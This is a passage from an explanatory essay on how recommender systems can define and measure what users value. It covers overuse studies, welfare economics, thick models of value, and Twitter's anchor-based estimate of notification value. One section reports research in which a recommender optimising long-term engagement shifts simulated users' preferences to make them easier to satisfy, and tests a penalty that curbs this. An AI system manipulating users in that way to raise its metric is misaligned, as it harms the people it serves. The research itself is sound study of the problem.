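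Their figures don't suggest that typical users have reached zero utility, though. In their 2026 brief, Allcott and colleagues put the cost of this overuse at about $20 billion a year across the United States, and cite estimates that a single platform benefits American users by between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year. The amount of overuse also varied widely, with self-control problems adding less than ten minutes a day for 22% of participants and more than 100 minutes for 13%. The participants were volunteers, and the experiment came before short video spread across the major platforms, so current figures could be quite different.

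The model also depends on users forecasting their use accurately, because they avoid a bad feed only if they know it is bad. In the same experiment, people who had neither the limits nor any payment underestimated their use over the next three weeks by 6.1 minutes a day, or about 4%. Even this small error removes the guarantee that utility can't go below zero. If the woman on the moreish feed expects to watch 7.5 videos but watches 4% more, her utility is about −0.3, and she keeps coming back.

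Habits depart further from the model, in which each session starts afresh. Allcott and colleagues paid some participants $2.50 for every hour by which they cut their use over three weeks. Their use fell by 56 minutes a day, and it was still 19 minutes a day lower in the three weeks after the payments stopped. Participants predicted this lasting effect quite accurately. Yet those who knew the payments were coming cut back in advance by only 12% as much as the researchers' model predicts for people who fully account for their habits. They seem to have understood the habit without acting on that knowledge, which is not how a forward-looking system 2 should behave.

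Kleinberg and colleagues assume that every video in a session is drawn independently from the same pool. They defend this assumption by arguing that a session is short compared with everything a platform could show. *Temporal Content Consumption on TikTok* weakly supports the assumption, since it found about the same mix of topics in short and long sessions. But videos on the same topic can differ greatly in how hard they are to stop watching, and a feed that learns from each reaction will not keep drawing from the same pool.

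In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) lets the algorithm learn during the session and system 2 respond strategically. In one example, a person wants calm music for work but is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting. Suppose she listens to ten songs once she starts on the singer, but only five once she starts on calm music. An algorithm that maximises listening will offer the singer unless she turns him down more than half the time. The algorithm learns from each refusal, but she misses a song she would have enjoyed.

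Shirali proves that this is worth doing only for people who look far enough ahead. Those who don't will end up with whatever serves the algorithm's objective. If users can also send a small signal that takes some effort, such as an extra click to show disinterest, they don't need to look nearly as far ahead. The result is purely theoretical, but it is a reason to offer a "not interested" button even if few people press it.

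Treating the outside value W as fixed is also a problem, because what people could be doing instead depends on what their friends are doing. Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, asked American college students how much money they would need to give up TikTok or Instagram for four weeks. On average, active users wanted $55 for TikTok and $47 for Instagram if they were the only ones leaving. But 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users were willing to pay to have the accounts of all participating students at their university deactivated, including their own.

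Many of these students benefit from using the app while everyone else is on it, but would prefer that it didn't exist. The most common reason they gave for staying was fear of missing out. Students who agree to take part in a deactivation study may like the apps less than other students do, so the percentages may not hold more widely. They probably don't reflect a general dislike of technology, because when the researchers ran the same experiment with map apps, students on average wanted to keep those apps.

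## Deciding what "value" should mean

The students in Bursztyn and colleagues' study didn't contradict themselves about TikTok, because the researchers asked them two different questions. Similarly, the answer to what users value depends on which of several reasonable meanings of "value" we use.

According to *Like It or Not* (Khosrowi and Beck, 2026), the usual justification for recommenders is that they estimate people's preferences and then recommend items that are good for them. This assumes that people are better off when they get what they prefer. The paper argues that recommenders lack a coherent normative foundation, meaning a sound account of why their recommendations count as good. *What Does it Mean to Give Someone What They Want?* (Thorburn, Stray and Bengani, 2022) makes the narrower point that an observer can't learn what people want or what is best for them by watching their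 choices.

### One viewer, five targets

Suppose a man spends half an hour every night watching outrage clips, short videos in which people on the other side of politics say infuriating things. He shouts at the screen and enjoys himself. By morning he wishes he had read a novel in bed instead. He would like to stand for his town council one day. He also thinks nobody should misquote people in public, although some of the clips cut out half of what the speaker said.

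A platform could mean at least five things by "what he values", and the clips score differently on each.

| Target | What the platform would need to know | How the clips score |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction in the moment | Is he enjoying this clip? | High |
| Endorsement on reflection | Is he glad the next day that he watched it? | Low |
| Progress towards his own goals | Does he understand his town's affairs better? | About zero |
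| Well-being over months | Are his sleep, mood and friendships better or worse than they would be without the clips? | Unknown until somebody makes the comparison |
| Principles about the shared information space | Would he want clips like this to reach everybody? | Low for the misleading ones |

Other angry videos could score well on most of the targets. If a clip shows a councillor losing her temper over a parking scheme, and shows the whole exchange, he may enjoy it, be glad the next day that he watched it, and learn something useful for his campaign.

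Each target also misses some of what he values. In the morning he may undervalue the fun he had, because it has faded and he is tired after a short night. Progress towards goals is a poor measure for evenings when he only wants to relax, since a comedy can be worth watching without helping him become a councillor.

Well-being is probably what most people would choose if they could have only one, but it describes a period of someone's life, not a single clip. A platform could compare the well-being of people who spent three months with different feeds, but this wouldn't show how much any one clip contributed, so the platform would still need another way to rank clips. Bernheim, an economist at Stanford, finds the idea of welfare as well-being intuitively appealing, but argues that attempts to measure it directly run into serious conceptual difficulties. A practical difficulty is that people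 asked how satisfied they are with their lives give extra weight to whatever has their attention, as the economists Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016) explain in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*. A survey that asks about screen time first and life satisfaction second may therefore exaggerate how much the clips matter.

The blog post *Preferences in Recommender Systems* (afairless, 2023) quotes two proposals from Thorburn, Stray and Bengani's article: ask people what they want, and use models that separate motives, behaviours and outcomes. The separation is useful for this viewer. His motive might be to unwind after work, his behaviour is watching half an hour of clips, and the outcome is that he goes to bed tense. A system that models only behaviour cannot represent that he didn't get what he came for.

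### Value and values

Value is an item's worth to a user, such as the enjoyment they get from a clip. Values are the principles or goals that a person or a society holds, such as accuracy, fairness or well-being. A user's belief that nobody should misquote people, for example, reflects their values. A company that promises to rank by "what users value" could mean either value or values.

The difference matters because a platform can deliver value to one person at a time. If he likes outrage clips and his neighbour likes gardening videos, each can have a separate feed. But his principle about misquotation also concerns what other people see. If the platform removes every misleading clip from his feed, his neighbours still see them, so he has as much reason to object as before.

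Principles can also conflict in a way that tastes don't. Another user might think that adults should see whatever they like and judge for themselves. Giving the two users separate feeds can't satisfy both, because each has a view about everyone's feed. This is one reason Stray and colleagues write about the values of societies as well as of individuals.

Public broadcasters have long dealt with such principles. *A Public Service Media Perspective on the Algorithmic Amplification of Cultural Content* examines the gap between personalisation and norms for curating culture. Several studies have shown that recommenders amplify some genres and creators and overlook others, but those studies don't define a proper selection. A broadcaster might decide, for instance, that its front page should always carry some work in a minority language. It could use click data to measure how much viewing it loses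 as a result, but not to decide whether the loss is justified.

### The dispute over true preferences

Even if a platform cares only about value to the individual, it may get conflicting evidence. A man might say at breakfast that he would like to read a novel that evening, then choose to watch clips at eleven at night. Economists have argued for years about whether it makes sense to call one of these choices his true preference and the other a lapse.

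Traditional welfare economics judges how well off people are by their own choices. Thoma (2020), in a discussion of the economist Robert Sugden's work, notes that this approach is attractive partly for its humility, since the economist doesn't claim to know other people's interests better than they do. But when choices change with circumstances that don't seem to matter, the choices alone don't show which valuation is right. In an experiment that Infante and colleagues describe, students who chose between a coffee mug and money valued the mug at a median of $3.12, while students who had already been given the mug wanted $7.12 to part with it.

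Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, keep choice as the basis of welfare and accept that it sometimes gives no answer. They describe each choice situation by a set of options, X, and an ancillary condition, d. An ancillary condition is a feature of the circumstances that may affect what someone chooses but that the person evaluating the outcome treats as irrelevant, such as the time of choosing or the order of a list. C(X, d) stands for whatever the person is willing to choose in that situation, and G for all the situations that the evaluator takes into account. Their criterion, written P*, is then:

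x P* y if y is not in C(X, d) for any situation (X, d) in G where both x and y are available

Under this criterion, x is better than y for someone who never chooses y when x is available. Suppose the man can also watch a shopping channel, but never does when either the clips or the novel is available. Both are then better for him than the shopping channel. But he sometimes chooses the novel over the clips and sometimes the reverse, so the criterion doesn't rank those two.

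Bernheim and Rangel prove that P* contains no cycles, such as x better than y, y better than z and z better than x, and that any criterion that draws finer distinctions must sometimes overrule a choice the person made. These results are a good argument for the criterion, but it gives a feed designer no guidance on the comparison that prompted the question.

To get further, they allow an evaluator to drop suspect choices from G. A choice is suspect if the person misunderstood the options, perhaps by overlooking something, forgetting it or wrongly predicting the consequences. Their example is American visitors to Britain who look left before stepping into the road, although the traffic comes from the right. Stepping out is not evidence that these people wanted to be hit by a car. Evidence for dropping a choice can come from psychology, neuroscience or a simple test of what the person knew.

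Whether the man's late choice of clips should count depends largely on what he believed at eleven o'clock. If he expected one clip and autoplay served him twenty, the choice is suspect, and setting it aside leaves the novel as the better option for him. If he knew he would watch for half an hour, the choice counts and the conflict remains. Bernheim and Rangel would also consider impairments that stop people from doing what they intend, but they want evaluators to state such judgements openly and support them with objective evidence where possible, so a designer's low opinion of outrage clips wouldn't be enough to discount his choice.

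Infante and colleagues see this as part of a wider programme, which they call preference purification, and they object to that programme. It involves treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and reconstructing what people would have chosen with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive ability and perfect self-control. In their view, this assumes that each person has an inner rational agent with consistent preferences, and that faulty psychology prevents that agent from acting on them.

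They test the assumption with a thought experiment about a cafeteria. Joe, an ordinary customer, takes whichever of cake and fruit is displayed more prominently. SuperReasoner has the same tastes and feelings as Joe, but flawless reasoning, knowledge and self-control. He knows exactly how much pleasure the cake would give him and how much good the fruit would do him. If these facts don't determine which is better overall, he makes no error by taking whichever is more prominent. So his choice can depend on the display, as Joe's does, and there may be no hidden preference between cake and fruit. The same could be true of a user who clicks on the first of two videos in a feed.

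The argument also applies to system 2, the reflective side whose preferences Kleinberg and colleagues count as the real ones. Infante and colleagues point out that conscious reasoning evolved later than automatic processes and may mainly assist them, so we can't assume that it has a complete and consistent set of preferences of its own.

They accept that some choices are plainly mistakes. When energy suppliers sell the same product under complicated tariffs, customers who overpay have made a mistake by any standard. The nearest equivalent in a recommender might be clicking on a headline that promises something the article doesn't contain. But most choices in a feed are more like the choice between cake and fruit, where neither option is plainly a mistake.

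Their objection is more damaging to programmes that claim to recover a complete set of hidden preferences than to Bernheim and Rangel, who define welfare by choices and make no claim about what lies behind them. Infante and colleagues complain that the basic criterion is unhelpful and that the refined one still ranks only options on which the remaining choices agree. *The Econ within or the Econ above* defends purification by distinguishing procedural rationality, which concerns how people reason, from structural rationality, which concerns whether their attitudes fit together. It argues that purification can rely on structural rationality without assuming an inner agent. But a student could make her attitudes to the mug fit together by settling on either $3.12 or $7.12, so structural rationality alone doesn't determine which figure to use.

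If the man says at breakfast that he would rather read, the safest conclusion is that his answer is good evidence of what he wants at breakfast. A designer who lets that answer overrule what he does at eleven needs a reason for giving it priority, and calling it "what he truly wants" only restates the decision.

### Thick models of value

In *Full-Stack Alignment*, Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) think the problem starts with the data, because a preference records that someone ranks A above B but not why. It looks the same whether it comes from a principle, an impulse, an addiction or pressure from friends. They see attempts to clean up preferences as an admission of this, because someone has to decide which conditions of a choice are irrelevant, and the preference data can't settle that.

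Edelman and colleagues also find it inadequate to write values down as plain text. The instruction "be helpful" doesn't settle whether a system should give a student the answers to a take-home exam, and people often supply political slogans when asked for their values. Edelman and colleagues propose thick models of value, which restrict the form a value can take and record the reasons behind it, while leaving people free to hold any values. They compare this to a grammar, which limits how people build sentences but not what they say.

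The most concrete example they give is Moral Graph Elicitation, a method developed by Klingefjord and colleagues. A language model interviews people about a difficult choice and asks what they would pay attention to in making it. In this method, a value is a criterion that people use in choosing and that matters to them for more than its usefulness in getting something else. When the question was how ChatGPT should advise a Christian girl considering an abortion, attending to whether the words are kind or supportive counted as a value, but "pro-life" and "pro-choice" did not.

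An interview with the man who watches outrage clips might start with a time when following politics felt worthwhile, perhaps during a row about a new housing estate. He says he paid attention to why each side wanted what it did, whether he had heard people out, and what somebody in his position could do. The model would store these three criteria and his reason for holding them, which is that he wants to be a councillor whom opponents can trust. It would leave out "the other lot are ruining the country", which is a slogan, and "it keeps me awake until the washing is done", which is only a means to an end.

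The model could also record that one value improves on another. He may have started with "keep up with every scandal" and come to think that "understand the decisions that affect my town" keeps what was good about it and adds what was missing. If he later changed back and couldn't give a reason, that would look more like drift.

A recommender could then judge clips by his criteria. It would rate the complete recording of the councillor's outburst highly and a ten-second extract poorly, although he might watch both to the end with equal pleasure. A recommender using preference data from his viewing would rate the two clips equally.

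Edelman and colleagues criticise purified preferences for depending on judgements from outside the data, but thick models depend on them too. Somebody has to decide that a slogan isn't a value, and the man might insist that mocking the powerful is part of a good life rather than a bad habit. Thick models do make the rules for what counts as a value explicit, so he can argue with them. Edelman and colleagues describe the approach as mostly theoretical, with few implementations. It also seems to offer little help with ordinary entertainment, because it separates values from tastes, and choosing between two comedies for his feed depends on his tastes.

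### When the feed changes the viewer

All these approaches become harder to apply if the recommender changes what people want. Suppose that in January the man prefers a calm news programme and finds outrage clips unpleasant. His feed shows him a few, then more, and by December he loves the clips and finds calm news dull. The feed is excellent by his December preferences but awful by his January ones, so anyone measuring its value to him has to choose which preferences to use.

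Some influence of this kind is unavoidable. *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems* (2023) describes people as partly constructing their preferences while using a recommender. *Recognising the importance of preference change* warns of a runaway loop in which recommendations change behaviour, behaviour changes preferences, and the system learns from the result. Making users more predictable also improves a recommender's predictions, so a system that aims at long-term engagement can get more of it by changing its users than by serving them as they are.

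*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes estimating how a new recommender would change users' preferences before releasing it. The researchers first train a model on records of what people saw and chose, so that it learns to infer users' preferences and how these change. They then use the model to simulate users of the new recommender. The model predicts what users would choose from a list and how their preferences would then change, the recommender produces another list, and the process repeats.

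To judge the result, they score the items that the simulated users choose in three ways:

- by the preferences users have at that moment, as ordinary engagement measures do
- by the preferences they started with
- by the preferences they would have developed with a recommender that showed items at random, which Carroll and colleagues call "natural" preference shifts

A penalised recommender is designed to maximise a weighted sum of all three, with equal weights in the experiments. It does best by choosing items that would please both the January man and the December man.

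In the experiments, preferences are positions on a circle, and an item is worth more the closer it is to the user's position. If value is the cosine of the angle between them, an item at 270° is worth 1 to a user who has moved from 130° to 270°, but it would have been worth −0.77 to him at his original position. An ordinary engagement score includes only the value at his current position.

Carroll and colleagues tested this on simulated users, because nobody can observe real people's preferences directly. The users all started near 130°, and their choices became more predictable around 80° and especially 270°, so a recommender could gain by moving them. One recommender maximised only the value of the next choice. Another used reinforcement learning, which learns by trial and error, to maximise engagement over the whole interaction.

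| Recommender | Score by current preferences | Score by starting preferences | Score by "natural" preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Long-term | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Long-term with penalty | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The long-term recommender got the most engagement by steering users into one region, where they chose things that had no value according to their original preferences. The penalty largely prevented this, but it also reduced engagement by about 30%, from 7.49 to 5.28, which is lower than the short-sighted system's engagement. Carroll and colleagues describe this loss as slight, but few companies would agree.

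The improvement in the other two columns is less impressive than it looks, because the penalised system was trained to raise those scores. More usefully, the penalty still worked when the researchers trained the recommender on a user model learned only from lists and choices, which are all the data a real platform would have. The learned model overrated the system without the penalty, putting its three scores at 7.17 in total when the simulated users' actual preferences gave 3.36. It ranked the two systems correctly, but a company relying on it would have underestimated the harm.

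The experiment shows that a recommender can have an incentive to change people and that a designer can reduce that incentive. It can't show how often this happens, because Carroll and colleagues deliberately built a setting that rewards manipulation. They wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much manipulation occurs in practice.

### Asking people which preferences they want

The penalty can apply even to changes that people welcome. Suppose a film service gradually introduces a fan of action films to slow Japanese dramas, and she comes to love them. A random selection would probably never have done this, so the service is penalised. In *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, Ashton and Franklin (2022) call the reasoning behind Carroll and colleagues' method promising but the execution lacking. They argue that no analysis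 of causes can separate welcome changes from unwelcome ones, and that a system has to learn people's meta-preferences (their preferences about their own preferences) to do so.

The man enjoys outrage clips and wishes he didn't, which makes them a guilty pleasure. Someone else may enjoy them and be proud of it, yet leave the same viewing history. A guilty pleasure doesn't necessarily call for action, though, because people can feel guilty about something without wanting to lose the taste for it. Ashton and Franklin therefore treat what someone would like to want in future as a separate matter. One of them, for example, dislikes mushrooms but wishes he liked them because he feels he is missing out.

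People also care how their preferences change. The man might be happy to lose interest in the clips after reading a book about the media, but resent finding out that the app had gradually reduced his interest without telling him. Ashton and Franklin suggest that a recommender that could predict its effect on someone's preferences should ask permission first, a little like the content warnings before a film. It could also show people what it has inferred about them. If a user's history suggested that she loved 1970s musicals, she could say that they aren't to her taste, and the system would treat that viewing as an exception.

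They report no experiment, and they admit that a recommender could get round the safeguard by changing the meta-preferences as well. They think meta-preferences are more stable than ordinary preferences, but leave open how easily a system could shift them. Bernheim and Rangel raise a deeper objection. When someone's choices at breakfast and at eleven conflict, asking him which should count produces a third choice, made away from the temptation as the breakfast choice was, so it isn't a neutral way to decide between them. Appealing to a still higher choice raises the same question again, with no natural place to stop.

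This objection is strong if the aim of consulting meta-preferences is to learn what is best for him. It is weaker if the aim is to get his permission, since he can give or refuse it without being an infallible judge of his own welfare. Consent seems the better reason for consulting meta-preferences, and it also explains why the app shouldn't secretly wean him off the clips even if he would be better off.

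No general rule yet solves the problem of changing preferences. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) presents a mathematical framework in which the same event can have a different value to a person before and after their preferences change. It compares eight natural ways to define what a system should aim for in such cases. Each may either permit undesirable influence or make the system too cautious to be practical.

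### What to write down before measuring

A designer has to make these choices before collecting data. Suppose a new ranking lowers enjoyment of each clip, raises the share of people who are glad the next day that they watched, and leaves well-being unchanged. A team that picks its target after seeing the results can call this a success or a failure as it likes. For the video app, a written definition made in advance might cover the following points:

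- **The target.** The team might choose endorsement the next day, and say why it prefers this to enjoyment at the time. If it combines several targets, it needs to state how much of one it would give up for another.
- **The unit and the period.** People can endorse a clip, an evening or a month of use, and their answers needn't add up. The man might be glad of every clip and still regret the evening.
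- **The alternative.** Half an hour of clips may be better than half an hour of advertisements and worse than sleep, so "valuable" needs a comparison.
- **The choices that don't count.** The team might exclude viewing that autoplay started within seconds of the previous clip, and should name the evidence that people hadn't understood what they were choosing.
- **The preferences that count if people change.** It might judge a year of use by both January's and December's preferences, and accept a large change only if users had agreed to it.
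- **The principles that apply whatever an individual enjoys.** A rule against misleading extracts belongs here, together with a record of who chose it, whether that was the staff, a regulator or the users themselves.

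## Estimating value from behaviour with one trusted signal

Even after the team behind the video app has written down its definition of value, it can't tell which clips meet that definition, because for most of them it has only a log of what people did. Twitter had the same problem with the notifications it uses to recommend posts. In *From Optimizing Engagement to Measuring Value*, Milli, Belli and Hardt (2021) proposed using everything a user did with a notification to estimate whether the user valued it. Their method relies on one action whose meaning they assumed. Milli was an intern at Twitter, Belli worked there and Hardt was a paid consultant, so they could try the method on data from millions of users.

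Milli and colleagues borrowed the idea from the social sciences, where researchers routinely measure things that nobody can observe, such as political ideology. A study of socio-economic status, for instance, might record people's income and wealth and use a statistical model to infer their status from both. Status is then a latent variable, meaning an unobserved quantity that researchers infer from observed ones. They treat the value of a notification in the same way. Kleinberg and colleagues model only how much people consume, but they mention this approach as a natural way to learn from several signals, given concrete assumptions about how each one relates to utility.

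### A hidden yes or no

In the model, V is 1 if the user values a notification and 0 if not. Each logged action is also a yes or a no: the user clicked or didn't, replied or didn't, and so on. The aim is to calculate

P(V = 1 | behaviours)

which is the probability that the user values the item, given everything they did with it. A platform could use this number in place of the weighted sum of likes, reposts and replies. Nobody would then have to decide by hand how many likes a reply is worth.

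Milli and colleagues connect V to the actions with a Bayesian network, which is a diagram in which each variable is a point and arrows join some of the points, together with a table of probabilities for each variable. An arrow from clicking to replying means that the chance of a reply depends on whether the user has clicked. Clicking is then called the parent and replying the child. Two variables with no arrow between them are assumed to have no direct connection, so any correlation between them must come from other variables in the diagram.

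The log doesn't record V, so the network alone isn't enough to estimate it. A computer could sort the notifications into two hidden groups that explain the clicks and replies fairly well, but this wouldn't show which group people valued, or whether the groups had anything to do with value at all. Someone has to supply a connection between V and the log.

### What makes a good anchor

Milli and colleagues make that connection with an anchor, an observed behaviour whose relation to value the designer assumes. Their anchor, A, was pressing the "See less often" button that Twitter showed beside notifications. They assumed that people never press it on something they value, so P(V = 1 | A = 1) = 0. Other strong complaints, such as reporting a post, could also be anchors, with a probability close to 0, and so could strong praise, with a probability close to 1.

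Earlier researchers had used anchors for problems where the answer was easier to check. *Anchored Discrete Factor Analysis* (2015) applied them to questions on the programming site Stack Overflow. A question with the word "unix" in its title very probably belongs under the tag "unix", but many questions about Unix don't have the word in the title. The word is a reliable but incomplete sign, much like a complaint button. The paper also used anchors on medical records from an emergency department, where a doctor chose them for 23 conditions.

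In the medical version by Halpern, Horng and Sontag (2016), in *Clinical Tagging with Joint Probabilistic Models*, an anchor can have only one parent, the condition it indicates. Milli and colleagues relax this rule, because what people do with a notification affects whether they complain about it. They make three assumptions instead:

- **The anchor responds to value.** Whatever else the user did, the chance of a press differs between items they value and items they don't. Formally, P(A = 1 | B = b, V = 1) ≠ P(A = 1 | B = b, V = 0) for every combination b of the other behaviours B.
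- **The anchor has no children.** Pressing the button doesn't influence the other behaviours. This is plausible for a complaint, which is usually the last thing a person does with an item.
- **A press means the same whatever came before it.** Once someone has pressed the button, knowing whether they clicked first reveals nothing more about value. Formally, P(V = 1 | A = 1, other parents of A) = P(V = 1 | A = 1).

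Strictly, the first assumption can hold only for notifications that the user saw in the app's notifications tab, because the button appears nowhere else.

### Counting unvalued favourites

An example with invented behaviour shows how the method works. Twitter's algorithm has selected 1,000 notifications, and we assume, as Milli and colleagues do, that users value half of them.

To learn how clicking relates to value, the platform first compares the selected notifications with others it sent at random. Suppose users click on 10% of the random notifications and 20% of the selected ones. Milli and colleagues assume that users value none of the random notifications, so 10% is the click rate for unvalued notifications. At that rate, the 500 unvalued notifications among those selected should get 50 clicks. The selected notifications got 200 clicks in total, which leaves 150 for the valued ones.

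Suppose users press "See less often" on 14 of the 1,000 notifications, 5 they had clicked and 9 they hadn't. By assumption, they valued none of the 14.

| | Valued | Unvalued | Presses of "See less often" | Press rate on unvalued items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clicked | 150 | 50 | 5 | 5/50 = 0.10 |
| Not clicked | 350 | 450 | 9 | 9/450 = 0.02 |

Finally, users click and then favourite 60 of the notifications (Milli and colleagues use "favourite", Twitter's older name for a like). The user also presses "See less often" on one of the 60. People press this button on one in ten of the unvalued items they click, so one press suggests about 1/0.10 = 10 unvalued items among the favourites. That leaves about 50 valued items, so the probability of value given a favourite is 50/60 = 0.83, compared with 150/200 = 0.75 given a click.

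Customs officers could reason the same way. If they know they catch one smuggler in ten, and they catch one on a ferry, they can estimate that about ten were on board without knowing who the other nine were.

In the example, for any action that always follows a click, the estimated share of unvalued items is the share with a press, divided by 0.10. Among such actions, the method therefore gives the highest rank to the one that people least often combine with a press.

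### The calculation in general

The method needs four inputs:

- the frequency of every combination of observed behaviours, including the anchor, which comes from the log
- the overall share of valued items, P(V = 1), which Milli and colleagues set to 0.5
- the meaning of the anchor, P(V = 1 | A = 1), which they set to 0
- the distribution of the anchor's other parents given value, which in the example means the click rates of 30% on valued items and 10% on unvalued ones

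They prove that, under the three assumptions, these inputs give a single answer for the probability of value given all behaviours. The last step of the calculation is a matrix adjustment, which they take from an epidemiology textbook. For the favourites, it amounts to solving two equations:

1 = 0.10 × unvalued + 0 × valued

59 = 0.90 × unvalued + 1 × valued

The left-hand sides are the favourites with and without a press. The first equation adds up the presses expected from unvalued and valued favourites, and the second adds up the favourites on which no press is expected. The solution is again 10 unvalued and 50 valued. In matrix form, with Q for the observed numbers, R for the press rates and S for the hidden numbers, this is

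Q = R S, so S = R⁻¹ Q

The inverse R⁻¹ exists only if the press rate differs between valued and unvalued items, so the method needs the first assumption. When the anchor has several parents, the calculation runs separately for each combination of them, such as "clicked" and "not clicked", and adds up the results.

The method doesn't require the zero in the first equation. Suppose one press in five is a mistake, made on an item the user valued. Of the five presses on clicked items, four are then on unvalued items and one is on a valued item, so the press rates become 4/50 and 1/150. The estimate rises from 0.83 to 0.86. In this example, a few mistaken presses change the estimate only slightly, as long as they are equally likely on favourited items and others.

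### The Twitter notifications

Milli and colleagues fitted their model to three days of data on notifications that Twitter's machine-learning system had chosen. Typical notifications alerted people that several accounts had just liked a post, or that a user had just posted for the first time in a while. People usually got fewer than one a day. They could open a notification from the phone's home screen or click on it in the notifications tab, and could then favourite, retweet, quote or reply to the post, follow a link or watch a video. The log also recorded whether they lingered for more than 6, 12 or 20 seconds, whether they stayed active in the app for long afterwards, and whether they turned notifications off.

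In the network, arrows run from value to each of these behaviours except seeing the notification in the tab, which Milli and colleagues treat as chance because people may have gone there to look at something else. Clicking and opening have arrows to everything a user can do with the post afterwards. The four parents of "See less often" are value, seeing the notification in the tab, clicking and opening.

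They compared this full model with two simpler ones. One left out the arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often". The other, a naive Bayes model, assumed the behaviours are unrelated once value is known. The table gives the estimated probability of value for each behaviour, averaged over whatever else the user did.

| Behaviour | Naive Bayes | Without the arrows from clicking and opening to "See less often" | Full model |
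|---|---|---|---|
| Turned notifications off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Clicked | 0 | 0.316 | 0.652 |
| Opened from the home screen | 0 | 0.442 | 0.685 |
| Stayed active in the app | 0 | 0.157 | 0.719 |
| Watched a video | 0 | 0.254 | 0.772 |
| Lingered over 6 seconds | 0 | 0.264 | 0.802 |
| Followed a link | 0 | 0.320 | 0.836 |
| Replied | 0.358 | 0.570 | 0.932 |
| Lingered over 12 seconds | 0 | 0.245 | 0.948 |
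| Favourited | 0.579 | 0.672 | 0.949 |
| Retweeted | 0.680 | 0.720 | 0.956 |
| Lingered over 20 seconds | 0.019 | 0.296 | 0.991 |
| Quoted | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Most of the zeros under naive Bayes replace negative probabilities, which are impossible. The calculation gave negative values for eight of the thirteen behaviours, including −1.194 for a click and −99.74 for turning notifications off, and Milli and colleagues set these to 0.

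### Why people click before they complain

In the worked example, such an answer results from removing the arrow from clicking to "See less often". The model then has to use one press rate for all unvalued items, 14/500 = 0.028. With a single press among the 60 favourites, it estimates that 1/0.028, or about 36, of them were unvalued. The estimated probability that the user valued a favourited post falls from 0.83 to 0.40. This is below the model's starting probability of 0.5, so the model treats a favourite as evidence that the user did not value the post.

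With other numbers, the model can give an impossible result. Suppose people watched a video in 50 of the notifications they clicked and pressed "See less often" on two of these. A press rate of 0.028 implies that about 71 of the 50 were unvalued, so the estimated probability of value is −0.43. With the correct press rate of 0.10, the probability is 0.60.

On Twitter, users could press the button without clicking first, so Milli and colleagues initially saw no need for an arrow from clicking to pressing. When most behaviours came out as signs of low value, they investigated and found that people were more likely to press the button after clicking or opening a notification. Their explanation is that users need information before they can judge a notification. One that says someone has posted after a long silence doesn't show what the post is about, so the user clicks, reads the post, and then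 decides to see fewer such notifications.

The naive Bayes estimates indicate how strong this pattern was. Subtracting a behaviour's estimate from one and doubling the result gives the rate at which users pressed "See less often" on notifications with that behaviour, relative to the average notification. Users pressed the button about 4.4 times as often on notifications they had clicked as on notifications in general, but only about 0.64 times as often on those they had retweeted. Part of the difference for clicks arises because people click in the notifications tab, the only place where they can press the button. A model that ignores how people come to complain will attribute the complaint to the click.

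A platform that simply checked which actions go together with complaints would have the same problem, because it would also conclude that clicks are a bad sign. Milli and colleagues expect the lesson to apply to recommenders generally, and it seems likely to hold wherever people have to open something to find out what it is.

### How convincing the results are

Under the full model, every behaviour except turning notifications off raises the probability of value above 0.5. Clicks are weak evidence of value, while favourites and retweets are strong evidence. In a workshop reported in *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), industry participants said that actions which take more time or effort tend to matter more for long-term user retention. For example, they considered reposting with a comment a stronger signal than reposting without one. The Twitter model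 likewise ranks quotes above retweets, and lingering for 20 seconds above lingering for 6. This agreement is encouraging, but retention is only a proxy for value.

The full model also accounts for combinations of behaviours. People who opened a notification from the home screen and then stayed active in the app had a 0.906 probability of having valued it, compared with 0.685 for everyone who opened one. Staying active made almost no difference among people who clicked in the tab, where the probability was 0.641, compared with 0.652 for clicks in general. This makes sense because someone in the tab was already using the app and may have stayed for other reasons. A weighted sum that gives the same points for staying active in both cases can't make this distinction. Engineers could add a separate term for "opened and then stayed", but they would have to think of it and choose its weight themselves.

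All this shows that the results look reasonable to the people who built the model. Milli and colleagues call this evidence based on internal structure, one of five kinds described in the standard handbook on psychological testing. It is fairly weak evidence here, because they added the crucial arrows after the simpler model had given results they thought were wrong, so the revised model was likely to match their expectations. In their favour, the arrows represent a pattern they found in the data, which is a better reason for adding them than wanting neater results.

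They deliberately report no engagement figures, since a measure of value that differs from engagement can't be judged by engagement. They also don't compare their estimates with what users say they value, although they suggest surveys as one way to do so. The earlier work on anchors had records to compare with. Hospital billing codes served as a record of which conditions the emergency patients had, and Stack Overflow users had tagged their own questions. Twitter had no such record, so the figure of 0.949 for a favourite might be close to or far from the share of favourited posts that users would say they valued.

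### What depends on the assumed shares

The method is meant to work from a single trusted signal, but it also requires estimates of how often people click on things they value and on things they don't. Milli and colleagues estimate these rates from the random and selected notifications, and they warn that the estimates are rough. The estimates depend on the assumptions that users value none of the random notifications and half of the selected ones.

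In the worked example, the 0.75 for a click was calculated without using any presses of "See less often". Likewise, in the full Twitter model, the figures for clicks and opens come from the comparison with random notifications and do not depend on the anchor. These figures also cast some doubt on the assumption behind them. If the three days of data resembled the selected notifications, the 0.652 for clicks implies that people clicked on random notifications about 70% as often as on selected ones, which makes it hard to believe that they valued none of the random ones.

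Suppose instead that users value 20% of the random notifications, with everything else in the example unchanged. To match the overall click rates of 10% and 20%, users must now click on about 37% of valued items and only 3.3% of unvalued ones. That leaves about 17 clicks on unvalued items instead of 50, so the press rate rises from 0.10 to 0.30. One press among the favourites now suggests only about three unvalued items, and the probability of value rises from 0.83 to 0.94, even though the log is identical.

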